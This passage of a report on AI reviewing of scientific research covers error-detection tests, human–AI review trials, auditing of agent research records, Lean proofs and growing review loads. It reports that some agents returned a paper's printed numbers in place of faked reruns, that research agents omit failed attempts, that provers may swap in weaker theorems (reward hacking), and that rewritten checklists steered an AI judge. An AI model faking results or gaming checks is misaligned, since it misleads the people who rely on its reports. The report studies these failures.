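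The 6.1% might be too low, because Son and colleagues counted every report that matched no known error as a false alarm, and a published paper can contain errors that nobody has acknowledged. To check, they asked experts to examine o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports on a few withdrawn papers. The experts found one real error not on the list, a surface area given in the wrong unit. The rest were misunderstandings. In a mathematics paper, both models reported errors only in section 3, the only section that the real mistake did not affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported that two acid concentrations contradicted each other, but one was measured before mixing and the other after.

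Detection rates were much higher in Litvak's test, which used 100 planted errors in ten psychology papers. He ran it between March and June 2026 on models from three companies and on two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The table shows seven of the eleven systems.

| AI reviewer | Comments on the ten papers | Planted errors found, of 100 | Comments per planted error found |
|---|---|---|---|
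| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 512 | 71 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 704 | 66 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 356 | 60 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink | 305 | 57 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 227 | 52 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 203 | 42 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 125 | 30 | 4.2 |

Systems that made more comments generally found more errors. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning found 19 more errors than Claude Opus 4.8, but it made 285 more comments, or 15 for each additional error. Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct, so the last column is not a false alarm rate. He used a language model to match comments to planted errors and checked only some of the results himself.

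The rise from 21% to 71% doesn't show how much AI reviewers improved in a year. GPT-5.5 is a much newer model than o3, but it also had an easier task in several ways. The SPOT errors were ones the papers' authors had missed, whereas Litvak made his up. Many of the SPOT errors were in images or advanced mathematics, while Litvak altered only text. GPT-5.5 also made far more comments, 51 per paper, while o3's rates imply that it made only three or four. SPOT papers had about one known error each, so most of o3's comments would have counted as false alarms even if it had found every known error.

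Running current models on the SPOT papers would be a fairer comparison, but the corrections and withdrawal notices have been public for some time and may be in newer models' training data. Litvak's result on planted errors has some independent support. He cites an experiment by another group that inserted errors into papers from eight subject areas, where the best arrangement found 71.6% of the errors.

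### Missing information

Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors in Litvak's test. The seven they missed were all omissions. From one paper, he had removed the statements about preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, and the statement that the paper reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many measures and reported only the best. None of the systems flagged the missing statements.

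Unlike an inserted mistake, an omission can leave every sentence in a paper true, so a reviewer needs an idea of what a complete paper would contain to notice it. Language models seem to be poor at noticing omissions. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models often fail to identify what is missing from a shortened document even when they are also given the original.

This weakness matters for AI-generated research because several of the faults that Luo and colleagues found in research agents were omissions, such as unreported attempts. A reviewer who has only the manuscript can't discover these but can ask about them. Human reviewers of clinical trials also overlooked most missing details until they had a form with a question about each one. A checklist might help AI reviewers too, and one of the studies described below tried this.

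### Scientists compare AI and human criticisms

Counting planted errors doesn't show whether authors would find a review useful. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from Nature and its sister journals. The journals had published the human reviews of these papers, and the AI reviewers worked from the manuscripts as they stood before review. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct and rated the significance of the correct ones. For those with at least some significance, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

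GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, while the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the highest-rated human, and all three models did better than the lowest-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

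The comparison favoured the AI reviewers in two ways. They could make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, whereas the human reviews averaged 8.8, so a person who ended a review with a list of misprints would lower their own score. The AI reviewers were also told to support each point with quotations, and the human reviewers were not. If the scores are the share of criticisms meeting all three standards, an AI review contained about 2.5 good criticisms (0.60 × 4.2). A human review of average length would have contained about 4.2 at the best human reviewer's rate (0.482 × 8.8).

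About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were unlike anything in the human reviews. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer made, about the same as a second human reviewer (25.8%). These percentages are not detection rates, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contained. Many of the criticisms also concerned judgement rather than error.

Kim and colleagues also identified 16 weaknesses that the AI reviewers shared and the human reviewers did not. Three of them accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of information spread over a long paper and its supplementary files, and treating minor issues as serious. The false alarm about acid concentrations in SPOT, a year earlier, resembles the second weakness, since the paper being checked mentioned the final concentration only once.

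### Code bugs that people overlooked

AI reviewers have a clearer advantage in code. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. For each project, two or three students fitted a model to data that change over time, such as cases of a disease, and submitted a report with its code. About five other students reviewed each project. The instructor then checked their points, added some and published a combined review.

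The researchers then had four agents review every project. All four ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could execute the code and could raise at most 15 points each. One had no special instructions, and the others had a checklist of good practice in this kind of modelling.

The agent without a checklist raised six or seven major points per project that did not appear in the human review, though the student reviewers had access to the same code. Many concerned code that ran normally but computed the wrong thing. For example, a disease model counted recoveries instead of new infections. Another program tested a model on simulated data instead of the real data, so the reported score was meaningless. The agent also noticed share prices loaded in reverse order and a setting of 365 trading days per year for a market that has about 252.

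The researchers confirmed selected cases but describe the findings as a whole only as "plausible", so the study provides no false alarm rate. The human reviewers were also students, although an instructor had checked their work. An experienced statistician with time to read the code might have found many of the same bugs. Journals rarely have such a reviewer, so students may be a fair stand-in for the review that code usually gets.

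On average, each of the four agents raised only 32% to 36% of the points in the human reviews, and all four missed the same 271 points.

| What people raised and all four agents missed | Points |
|---|---|
| Whether the argument is coherent and the conclusions follow | 79 |
| What the statistical results mean | 77 |
| Figures, tables and notation | 60 |
| How to change a model that fits badly | 40 |
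| Knowledge of the subject or the data | 15 |

The first two rows include unsupported conclusions. For example, people noticed that a report rejected a hypothesis and then drew a positive conclusion from the same test. Agents can catch such errors, as the AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study did, but they seem to catch them less reliably than they catch bugs.

The checklists changed what the agents looked for without clearly increasing how much they found. In about 13 of 16 projects from one semester, an agent with a checklist complained that the students had not compared their model with a simple alternative. The agent without a checklist never raised this. But the agents with checklists reported fewer faults in the code, and the four agents did not differ detectably in how many of the points made by human reviewers they also raised. In this study, an AI reviewer that could raise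 only a limited number of points used them on whatever its instructions emphasised. Two reviews, one with the checklist and one without, would probably have found more than either alone.

### Teams with and without ChatGPT

AI reviewers usually assist people rather than replace them, but people with an AI assistant don't necessarily find more errors. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code or data, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a result depends on particular choices).

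The organisers had chosen 12 papers that they already knew contained coding errors. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. People in AI-led teams could not read the paper, the code or the data, and had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance. An error counted as major if it could in principle affect the paper's claims.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
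|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-led teams did worst on every measure. More surprisingly, AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI. After adjustment for differences between events and teams, the gap was 1.02 major errors per team (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74). The researchers had named major errors as a main outcome before most of the events took place, so they did not choose it for its striking result.

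Other results from the trial make the gap look less certain. Human-only teams varied greatly in how many major errors they found, so a few very successful teams may have raised the average. Human-only teams that used Stata, a commercial statistics program, found significantly more major errors than all other groups. Brodeur and colleagues also compared the share of known errors that each team missed. That share was only 4.2 percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams than for human-only teams, a difference that chance could easily explain.

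The 103 teams in the trial missed an average of 84.6% of the known errors in real research code. Combined with the adjusted differences between the groups, this implies that human-only teams found about 22% of the errors, AI-assisted teams about 18% and AI-led teams about 7%. The human-only teams missed almost four fifths even though they had up to three researchers, the code, several hours and instructions to look for errors.

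### Why help might lower detection

The trial can't show why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT suggested many small, plausible problems, and the teams spent their time on those instead of checking how the main variables were built. This would fit with the teams finding slightly more minor errors, although that difference was not statistically significant.

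AI-assisted teams may also have read less of the code. In discussion groups held afterwards, their members described handing small tasks to the AI, such as finding files and writing routine code. This saves effort, but a person who looks for a file by hand sees other files on the way and learns how the analysis fits together. Often, only someone with that overview can see a major error. However, the participants already knew the main results and may have looked for explanations that fitted them.

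Automation bias is another possible explanation. A team that asks ChatGPT whether a script contains errors and receives a reassuring answer may stop looking. However, AI-assisted teams that sent more prompts found more errors, which is the opposite of what automation bias alone would predict. This comparison was small and not statistically significant, and more capable teams may have chosen to use ChatGPT more.

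The difference could also come from effort rather than the tool. Everyone knew which group they were in, and every participant became a co-author whatever their team found. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that skilled programmers may have tried harder when the result depended on them alone, while others left some of the responsibility to the AI. Reviewers could respond the same way if editors give them an AI tool.

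The AI models in the trial are now old. Teams mainly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at events held between February and November 2024. ChatGPT could run Python but not the papers' Stata and R programs, and participants complained of lost context and long rounds of debugging. Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% success rate of AI-led teams as a lower limit on what an automated system could do. Current agents did sound engineering in the shadow evaluations of 2026, so they would very probably reproduce more of these papers.

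The result for AI-assisted teams may become outdated more slowly, because it depends partly on how people divide their attention. There is weak evidence that better tools help. In an experiment by Queen and colleagues with eight participants, people with an audit agent found more planted errors. Nobody has repeated the trial by Brodeur and colleagues with current models.

### How many opinions are nine AI reviewers worth?

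One way to reduce errors is to ask several AI reviewers and combine their answers. This works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose that *n* reviewers each score a paper, that their scores contain equally large random errors, and that the errors of any two have a correlation *c*. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging the scores reduces the variance of the error, which measures its typical size, to this fraction of a single reviewer's:

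(1 + (n − 1) × c) / n

With *k* fully independent reviewers, the fraction would be 1/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

| Correlation | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

At a correlation of 0.44 between reviewers, nine reviewers are worth about two independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent reviewers can never exceed 1/c, where c is the correlation, or about 2.3 here. Averaging the scores also doesn't correct a misconception that all the reviewers share.

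The reviews of Nature-family papers suggest that AI reviewers resemble each other more than people do. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. These figures use a different measure from the 27.1% and 25.8% above, and they are not correlations, so they can't go into the formula. The limit of five points may explain some of the difference, because reviewers who must choose a few main problems are more likely to choose the same ones. Still, the models were clearly less varied than a group of scientists, even though they came from different companies and had different training data.

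Litvak's results also show that AI reviewers share blind spots. If each of his eleven systems had the same chance of finding every error, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would be the product of their separate miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

Eleven AI reviewers together missed seven of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently of one another, they would almost certainly have found all 100 between them. Some of the eleven were the same model with different settings, which makes shared misses more likely.

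Even so, combining the systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. The formula applies to averaged scores, but Litvak pooled the systems' lists, counting an error as found if any system reported it. Pooling keeps errors that voting can discard because only one reviewer noticed them. If three independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding an error, at least one will find it 66% of the time, but at least two will do so only 22% of the time. An editor who keeps only the points that most AI reviewers agree on would have fewer false alarms but would lose most of the benefit of asking several.

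Running the same model again seems to help less than running a different one. In SPOT, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one attempt and 37.8% in four. If every error had been equally hard to find and the attempts had been independent, four attempts would have found 56% (1 − 0.816⁴). Litvak ran the models from the three large companies three more times and found no additional errors.

Agreement among AI reviewers is especially poor evidence that a paper is sound when the paper was written to impress. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *BadScientist* that AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%, sometimes after raising concerns about the papers' integrity. An editor who looked only at the final scores would miss those concerns.

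### The cost of false alarms

An AI review can cost very little. Litvak paid about $0.30 per paper for GPT-5.5 and about $50 for Refine.ink. The larger burden is the time people need to decide which reports are right.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, or about 9.5 minutes each. At that speed, judging the 51 comments that GPT-5.5 made on an average paper in Litvak's test would take about eight hours, and judging Claude Opus 4.8's 23 comments would take less than four. By comparison, reviewers in the BMJ training trial spent about two hours on their entire review. The pooled list that covered 93 errors came from about 3,600 comments on ten papers. Judging all of those comments would take 58 hours per paper if the duplicates weren't merged first.

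If a person needs *t* minutes to judge a report and a share *p* of the reports are correct, each confirmed error costs:

t / p

This gives about 2.6 hours per error for o3 in SPOT, where *p* was 6.1%, and about 11 minutes for the checker in *To Err Is Human*, where *p* was 83.2%. The latter had the easier job of finding clear-cut mistakes.

The share of correct reports also depends on the paper. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 60% of the errors in any paper and raises three false alarms per paper, and each report takes 9.5 minutes to judge.

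| Errors per paper | Correct reports per paper | Share of reports that are correct | Time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 67% | 14 minutes |
| 1 | 0.6 | 17% | 57 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 2% | 8 hours |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows, but as errors become rarer, people have to spend much more time checking its reports for each real error they find. This is another reason not to compare Litvak's test, in which every paper had at least ten errors, with ordinary reviewing. A person who has rejected 49 false alarms may also spend less than 9.5 minutes on the fiftieth report, which could be the correct one.

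Filtering can reduce the burden. One of the four agents in the study by Lee and colleagues challenged each of its own points and kept only those that survived. It still raised 32.5% of the human reviewers' points, about the same as the 32.3% raised by the agent without a checklist. The study did not measure whether the filter removed false alarms or correct findings that people had missed.

The 9.5 minutes is an average for scientists who knew the subfield, and it includes the time they spent getting familiar with each paper. Some reports take far longer. When the experts in the SPOT study could not settle whether a reported error was real, the researchers asked the paper's authors. A report is much easier to settle when it comes with a test, such as the input that crashed the molecule program, because a checker can run the code and see whether it fails.

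## Checking logs, reruns and formal proofs

Sound and flawed research can produce the same manuscript. In the leaf study, the luckiest of 20 useless modifications scored 83.7%, and a single modification that really works could score the same. If a paper on the useless modification doesn't mention the other 19 attempts, readers can't distinguish its result from a real improvement.

This limits what anyone can achieve by reading manuscripts. In a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound papers, a reviewer's accuracy is:

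(share of flawed papers flagged + share of sound papers cleared) / 2

If flawed papers read just like sound ones, a reviewer who flags 30% of the flawed papers will also flag 30% of the sound ones and clear the other 70%. The reviewer's accuracy is then 50%, no better than tossing a coin, and more time or expertise would not raise it. To do better, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the paper, such as the research record, a rerun of the work or, in mathematics, a proof that a computer can check.

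### Auditing the research record

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an AI auditor detect the four faults they had studied: easy benchmarks, data leakage, misused metrics and selection on test scores. Half of the test cases had the fault in question. The auditor judged them from the manuscript alone or from the manuscript, logs and code.

| Evidence | Accuracy | F1 | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
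|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript alone | 53.7% | 0.42 | about 34% | about 26% |
| With logs and code | 81.5% | 0.81 | about 79% | about 16% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the first two. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the detection rate with precision, the share of an auditor's reports that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

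Luo and colleagues say the result from manuscripts alone was poor because research agents leave information out of their papers to make them publishable.

Precision falls when faults are rarer, as it does with AI reviewers of manuscripts. If only 10 of 100 projects had a particular fault, the auditor with logs and code would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 14 of the 90 sound projects, so about a third of its reports would be correct.

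An earlier version of the study, in which the auditor was less accurate overall, gives separate rates for each fault. Each pair of figures gives the shares of flawed and sound projects that the auditor flagged, in that order.

| Fault | Manuscript alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
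| Selection on test scores | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |

The manuscript helped the auditor most in detecting easy benchmarks, probably because a paper has to name the datasets it uses. The auditor flagged sound projects for data leakage more often than flawed ones until it had the record. With the record, selection on test scores was the hardest fault to detect, and the auditor missed a third of the cases.

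The contrast for data leakage comes partly from how Luo and colleagues made the cases. Real leaks were too rare, so they changed the code of existing projects to put test data into the training set and altered the logs to match. They don't describe changing the manuscripts, so an auditor with only a manuscript probably had nothing to find. Some real leaks are visible in a manuscript, for example as an implausibly high score. The auditor also received rules for detecting the specific fault, whereas a reviewer of a new paper doesn't know which fault to look for.

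Queen and colleagues tested whether auditors notice when a report misstates the research record behind it. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's work on variable stars, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an auditor to identify the altered claims. They did this with five different selections of 25. As the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged an F1 of 0.965 when it had the research record and 0.268 when it had only the report.

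An auditor who flagged all 50 claims would catch every altered claim with a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.667. The auditor with only the report scored far lower, at 0.268, because it missed most of the altered claims. That score corresponds to finding between four and eight of the 25, depending on how many false alarms it raised. A score of 0.965 corresponds to finding at least 23.

### Evidence that auditors could not find

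Queen and colleagues ran the same test on the records of Kosmos and a general coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on both than on DiscoveryAgent's record, and two other models from the same family did worse still. The records usually contained the evidence, but the auditors did not always find it.

DiscoveryAgent saves each request together with the resulting report and the state of the code at that point. The Kosmos record consisted of 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files. The coding agent had left a single working folder in which logs, code, models and figures had piled up. Four of the altered claims show how this affected the audits:

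| What the altered report did | Where the evidence was | Audits that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the coverage of one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7% | In a file that the dataset summary only pointed to | 3 of 6 |
| Lowered the rate at which two rare star types were confused from 43% to 34% | In notebook output, not the main results table | 5 of 9 |
| Inflated scores for rare star types | In summaries that mixed results from different model versions | 7 of 9 |
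| Removed a warning that the same data had served for choosing and for testing a model | Spread over several experiments | 0 of 3 |

An auditor searching a long record can easily stop too soon, after finding a summary that seems to settle the question or a number that matches the claim but belongs to an older version of the model. The missing warning was even harder to detect because no single file contradicted the report. The auditor had to compare the record of the data used to choose a model with a separate record of the data used to test it.

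Queen and colleagues, who built DiscoveryAgent, used only one research task for this test. The claims came from three different reports, although the ranking held after the team adjusted for the type and difficulty of the altered claims. A well-organised record also does not remove the limits on what people can catch, since reviewers who had an audit agent for an hour still missed about 90% of planted errors.

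Both experiments mainly show whether a paper agrees with its record, and the two can agree even when the analysis is wrong. A paper that accurately described how DiscoveryAgent formed its false gene families would have matched the code, but its conclusion would still have been unreliable. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a check that compared the function names, parameter values, citations and metrics in an agent-written report with the underlying files. The check found no substantive mismatch but, according to the paper, does not replace a separate audit of the claims.

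An audit also depends on how complete the record is. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs. Automatic logs of every command and output are therefore more useful than the agent's own notes, which could contain the same false statement as the paper.

### Repeating the work

An auditor can run the code as well as read it. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, a tool that checks agent-written papers in both ways. It finds the code that corresponds to a paper's claims, runs code from the project and compares the evidence with the paper.

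A rerun here means running the same code on the same data. It requires the code, the data, compatible software and enough computing power, and it can confirm that the program produces the reported numbers. In a reimplementation, someone writes new code from the description of the method. This is much more work and requires a description complete enough to follow, but the new code is less likely to contain the same bug.

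The two checks would catch different errors in the leaf study:

| Error | Rerun | Reimplementation with the same photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No run produced the reported score | Finds it | Probably finds it |
| The scoring program computes the wrong quantity | Misses it | Probably finds it |
| Photographs of one leaf are in both the training and the test set | Misses it | Misses it if the split stays the same |
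| The score is the best of 20 attempts | Misses it | May reveal part of it |
| The paper claims an improvement on all crops but tested only tomatoes | Misses it | Misses it |

These entries are based on how the checks work, not on an experiment. In the fourth row, a newly trained classifier makes somewhat different mistakes on the same photographs, so part of the lucky gain may disappear. Only new photographs would show that the whole gain was luck.

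Reproducing a result is therefore weak evidence that the code is right. In the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, 94% of the teams without AI reproduced the selected results, although the organisers had chosen papers with known coding errors. The agent that wrongly ruled out a drift detector had also supplied a script that reproduced all its results.

A failed reimplementation is also hard to interpret. The original code may be wrong, the paper may have left out a detail, or the second programmer may have made a mistake. Even two correct programs can give slightly different scores, because training usually involves random choices. Somebody therefore has to decide how large a difference matters. Agreement is more convincing when the two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake, so two copies of one language model are a poor choice.

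Agents could make reruns much less work, but they can also fake them. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites a benchmark of social science papers in which agents sometimes returned the paper's printed numbers when they couldn't reproduce the results because materials were missing. Anyone who compared only the final numbers would have seen a match. Giving agents the paper modestly improved their overall accuracy, presumably because it explains the method. A sensible compromise would be to give them the methods section, withhold the results and require a log of the run.

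The conference study also found that authors can influence an agent's check without changing their research. It compared agents that received the authors' completed reproducibility checklist with agents that received a blank one. The answers affected which code the agents inspected or ran, and whether they asked the authors for clarification or corrections. The answers can direct an agent to the right file, but they could also steer it away from a problem. In an adversarial test that the study cites, rewriting the explanations in a checklist led an AI tool to judge papers more favourably, although the manuscripts had not changed.

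Some computations take too much computing to repeat. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* cites earlier work in which an agent sometimes reviewed training logs supplied by a paper's authors instead of repeating the full training. This checks only the record of the training, and it relies on the authors to supply genuine and complete logs. But asking authors also has benefits. In another study it cites, authors confirmed discrepancies between their papers and their code, and repaired errors.

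### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already accepted. An accepted proof covers every case the theorem describes, unlike a software test, which covers only the inputs someone chose to try.

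Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one the author meant to prove. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it replaces any negative answer with 0. It would therefore accept a proof that 2 − 3 = 0, which is false under the usual definition of subtraction. A theorem can also be empty. If it concerns all functions with two properties, and no function has both, any conclusion about those functions is formally true.

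To check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and look up its definitions. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. It matters particularly when the same agent writes the statement and the proof, because an agent that can't prove the intended theorem might prove a weaker one instead. If its developers reward every proof that Lean accepts, training could reinforce this, which would be a case of reward hacking.

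In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. When they wrote their paper later that month, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report, partly to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

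A reader could also misunderstand a correct statement, and Lean can't prevent people from overstating the theorem in a headline. The proof applies to fluids driven by an outside force, but most people who speak of "the Navier-Stokes problem" mean the version without one.

A second proof can provide further evidence that a result is correct. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Human mathematicians condensed the argument, and the proof was then formalised in Lean. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that an independent proof later reached the same bounds by a different method. This is similar to a successful reimplementation, and it makes a mistake in any one argument matter less.

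### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, selected from the model's work on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results were formalised in Lean.

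The first withdrawals came the next day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to a Retraction Watch report cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

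Accounts differ on who found the problems. OpenAI told Retraction Watch that it found them in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals. Both could be true if two groups found the same mistake. Who found it matters for judging review, because an internal audit that finds errors only after release was either late or incomplete.

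The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722 released. This is not an error rate, since nobody could have reviewed all 722 in a day, and some of the revisions concerned only citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have not been checked in Lean.

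Lean reliably catches sign errors inside a proof, because the faulty step would not follow from the previous one. It would not catch a wrong sign in the theorem's statement. Some of the 14 revisions changed statements and hypotheses, which a reader has to compare with the intended claim even when the proof is formal.

That comparison is difficult if the manuscript is hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". A Lean proof could still establish that the argument is valid, but without one, an expert who can't follow the text can't confirm the result or find any errors.

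Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. A valid proof stays valid however many failed attempts came before it, whereas a classifier's score is inflated if it is the best of 20 attempts. But the number of failures does matter if the method for choosing proofs sometimes accepts a wrong one. Suppose a model produces 300 correct proofs and 3,700 faulty ones, and an AI checker accepts all the correct ones and 2% of the faulty ones. About a fifth of the accepted proofs, 74 of 374, would then be faulty. A checker that looks excellent on a test with equal numbers of correct and faulty proofs could therefore leave many errors in such a collection. Lean avoids most of this problem because it should accept no faulty proofs, however many an agent submits.

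### When the checker is wrong

Some automatic checks are less dependable than Lean. In many areas of mathematics, researchers calculate a bound, a number that some quantity cannot exceed or fall below. With the bound, they can save a certificate containing the information a separate program needs to confirm it. If that program has a fault, it may approve invalid certificates.

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a case involving 289 bounds. The first report counted 269 of them as certified, but the checker was faulty, and only 188 passed a recheck. A new campaign then certified 203. None of the bounds turned out to be false.

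The original claim that 269 bounds were certified was still wrong, because 81 of the certifications failed the recheck. Those 81 bounds might have been true, but nobody had yet shown that they were. The mistake would also have been hard to see in a paper, where a bound approved by a faulty checker looks the same as one approved by a sound checker.

Many mathematicians use Lean, and the part of it that decides whether a proof is valid is deliberately small, so a serious fault there is more likely to be found. A checker written for a single project rarely gets that much scrutiny. Researchers can test such a checker with little effort by giving it certificates they know are wrong and confirming that it rejects them.

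## How the review burden grows with automation

Proof assistants can check thousands of proofs, but a person still has to read most research results. Agents now produce some kinds of results faster than their operators can read them, and several groups have measured or estimated the gap.

### Weeks of production, months of review

Gusev and Bernal Neira ran their agents for a few weeks in five areas of theory, including optimisation and thermodynamics. In a sixth area, catalysis, the agents proposed laboratory experiments. By 25 September 2026, they had produced material for 45 papers and eight experimental programmes. Of the papers, 22 were complete drafts, nine shared one long summary document, and 14 existed only as notes.

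The two researchers assume that one person needs three working days per item to check its correctness, novelty and usefulness and to get any errors corrected:

(45 + 8) × 3 = 159 working days

Reviewing the output would take one person more than seven months of full-time work. If the agents produced it in four weeks, about eight people would have had to review full time to keep pace with them. The agents' subscriptions cost $800 a month.

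The three days are an estimate that nobody has measured, and Gusev and Bernal Neira think it is more likely too low than too high. The drafts total 1,699 pages, so the reviewer would have to work through about 11 pages of technical argument a day, as well as the notes. Some of the results have Lean proofs, which reduces the work, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statements match the drafts.

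Sorting AI output takes time too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project that used AI to screen 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders assessed 200 of them and found 63 correct but only 13 meaningful, or about one meaningful solution for every 15 assessed. ScientistTwo, a Google system that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods, wrote 86 papers, and human reviewers read 33 of them.

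The load is smaller for scientists who use AI in ordinary work. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists based in the US or the UK. Among those whose work AI had sped up, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. For example, someone who saves eight hours a week and spends three of them checking still gains five. The figure doesn't show whether that is enough checking. Two of the three organisations behind the survey also develop or sell AI.

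### A company that doubled its output

The best measurements come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Because the number of developers also grew, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

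The table converts the study's percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests. It assumes the changes in review cover the same period as the growth in volume.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Requests without any human review rose ninefold. Reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout. The amount of careful review therefore seems to have depended on how many people were available, rather than on how much code arrived. AI review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of requests to 84%.

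The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. The study calls the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. Neither is a good measure of missed errors, because someone has to notice a problem before reversing a change, and lenient reviewers keep the merge rate high. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains.

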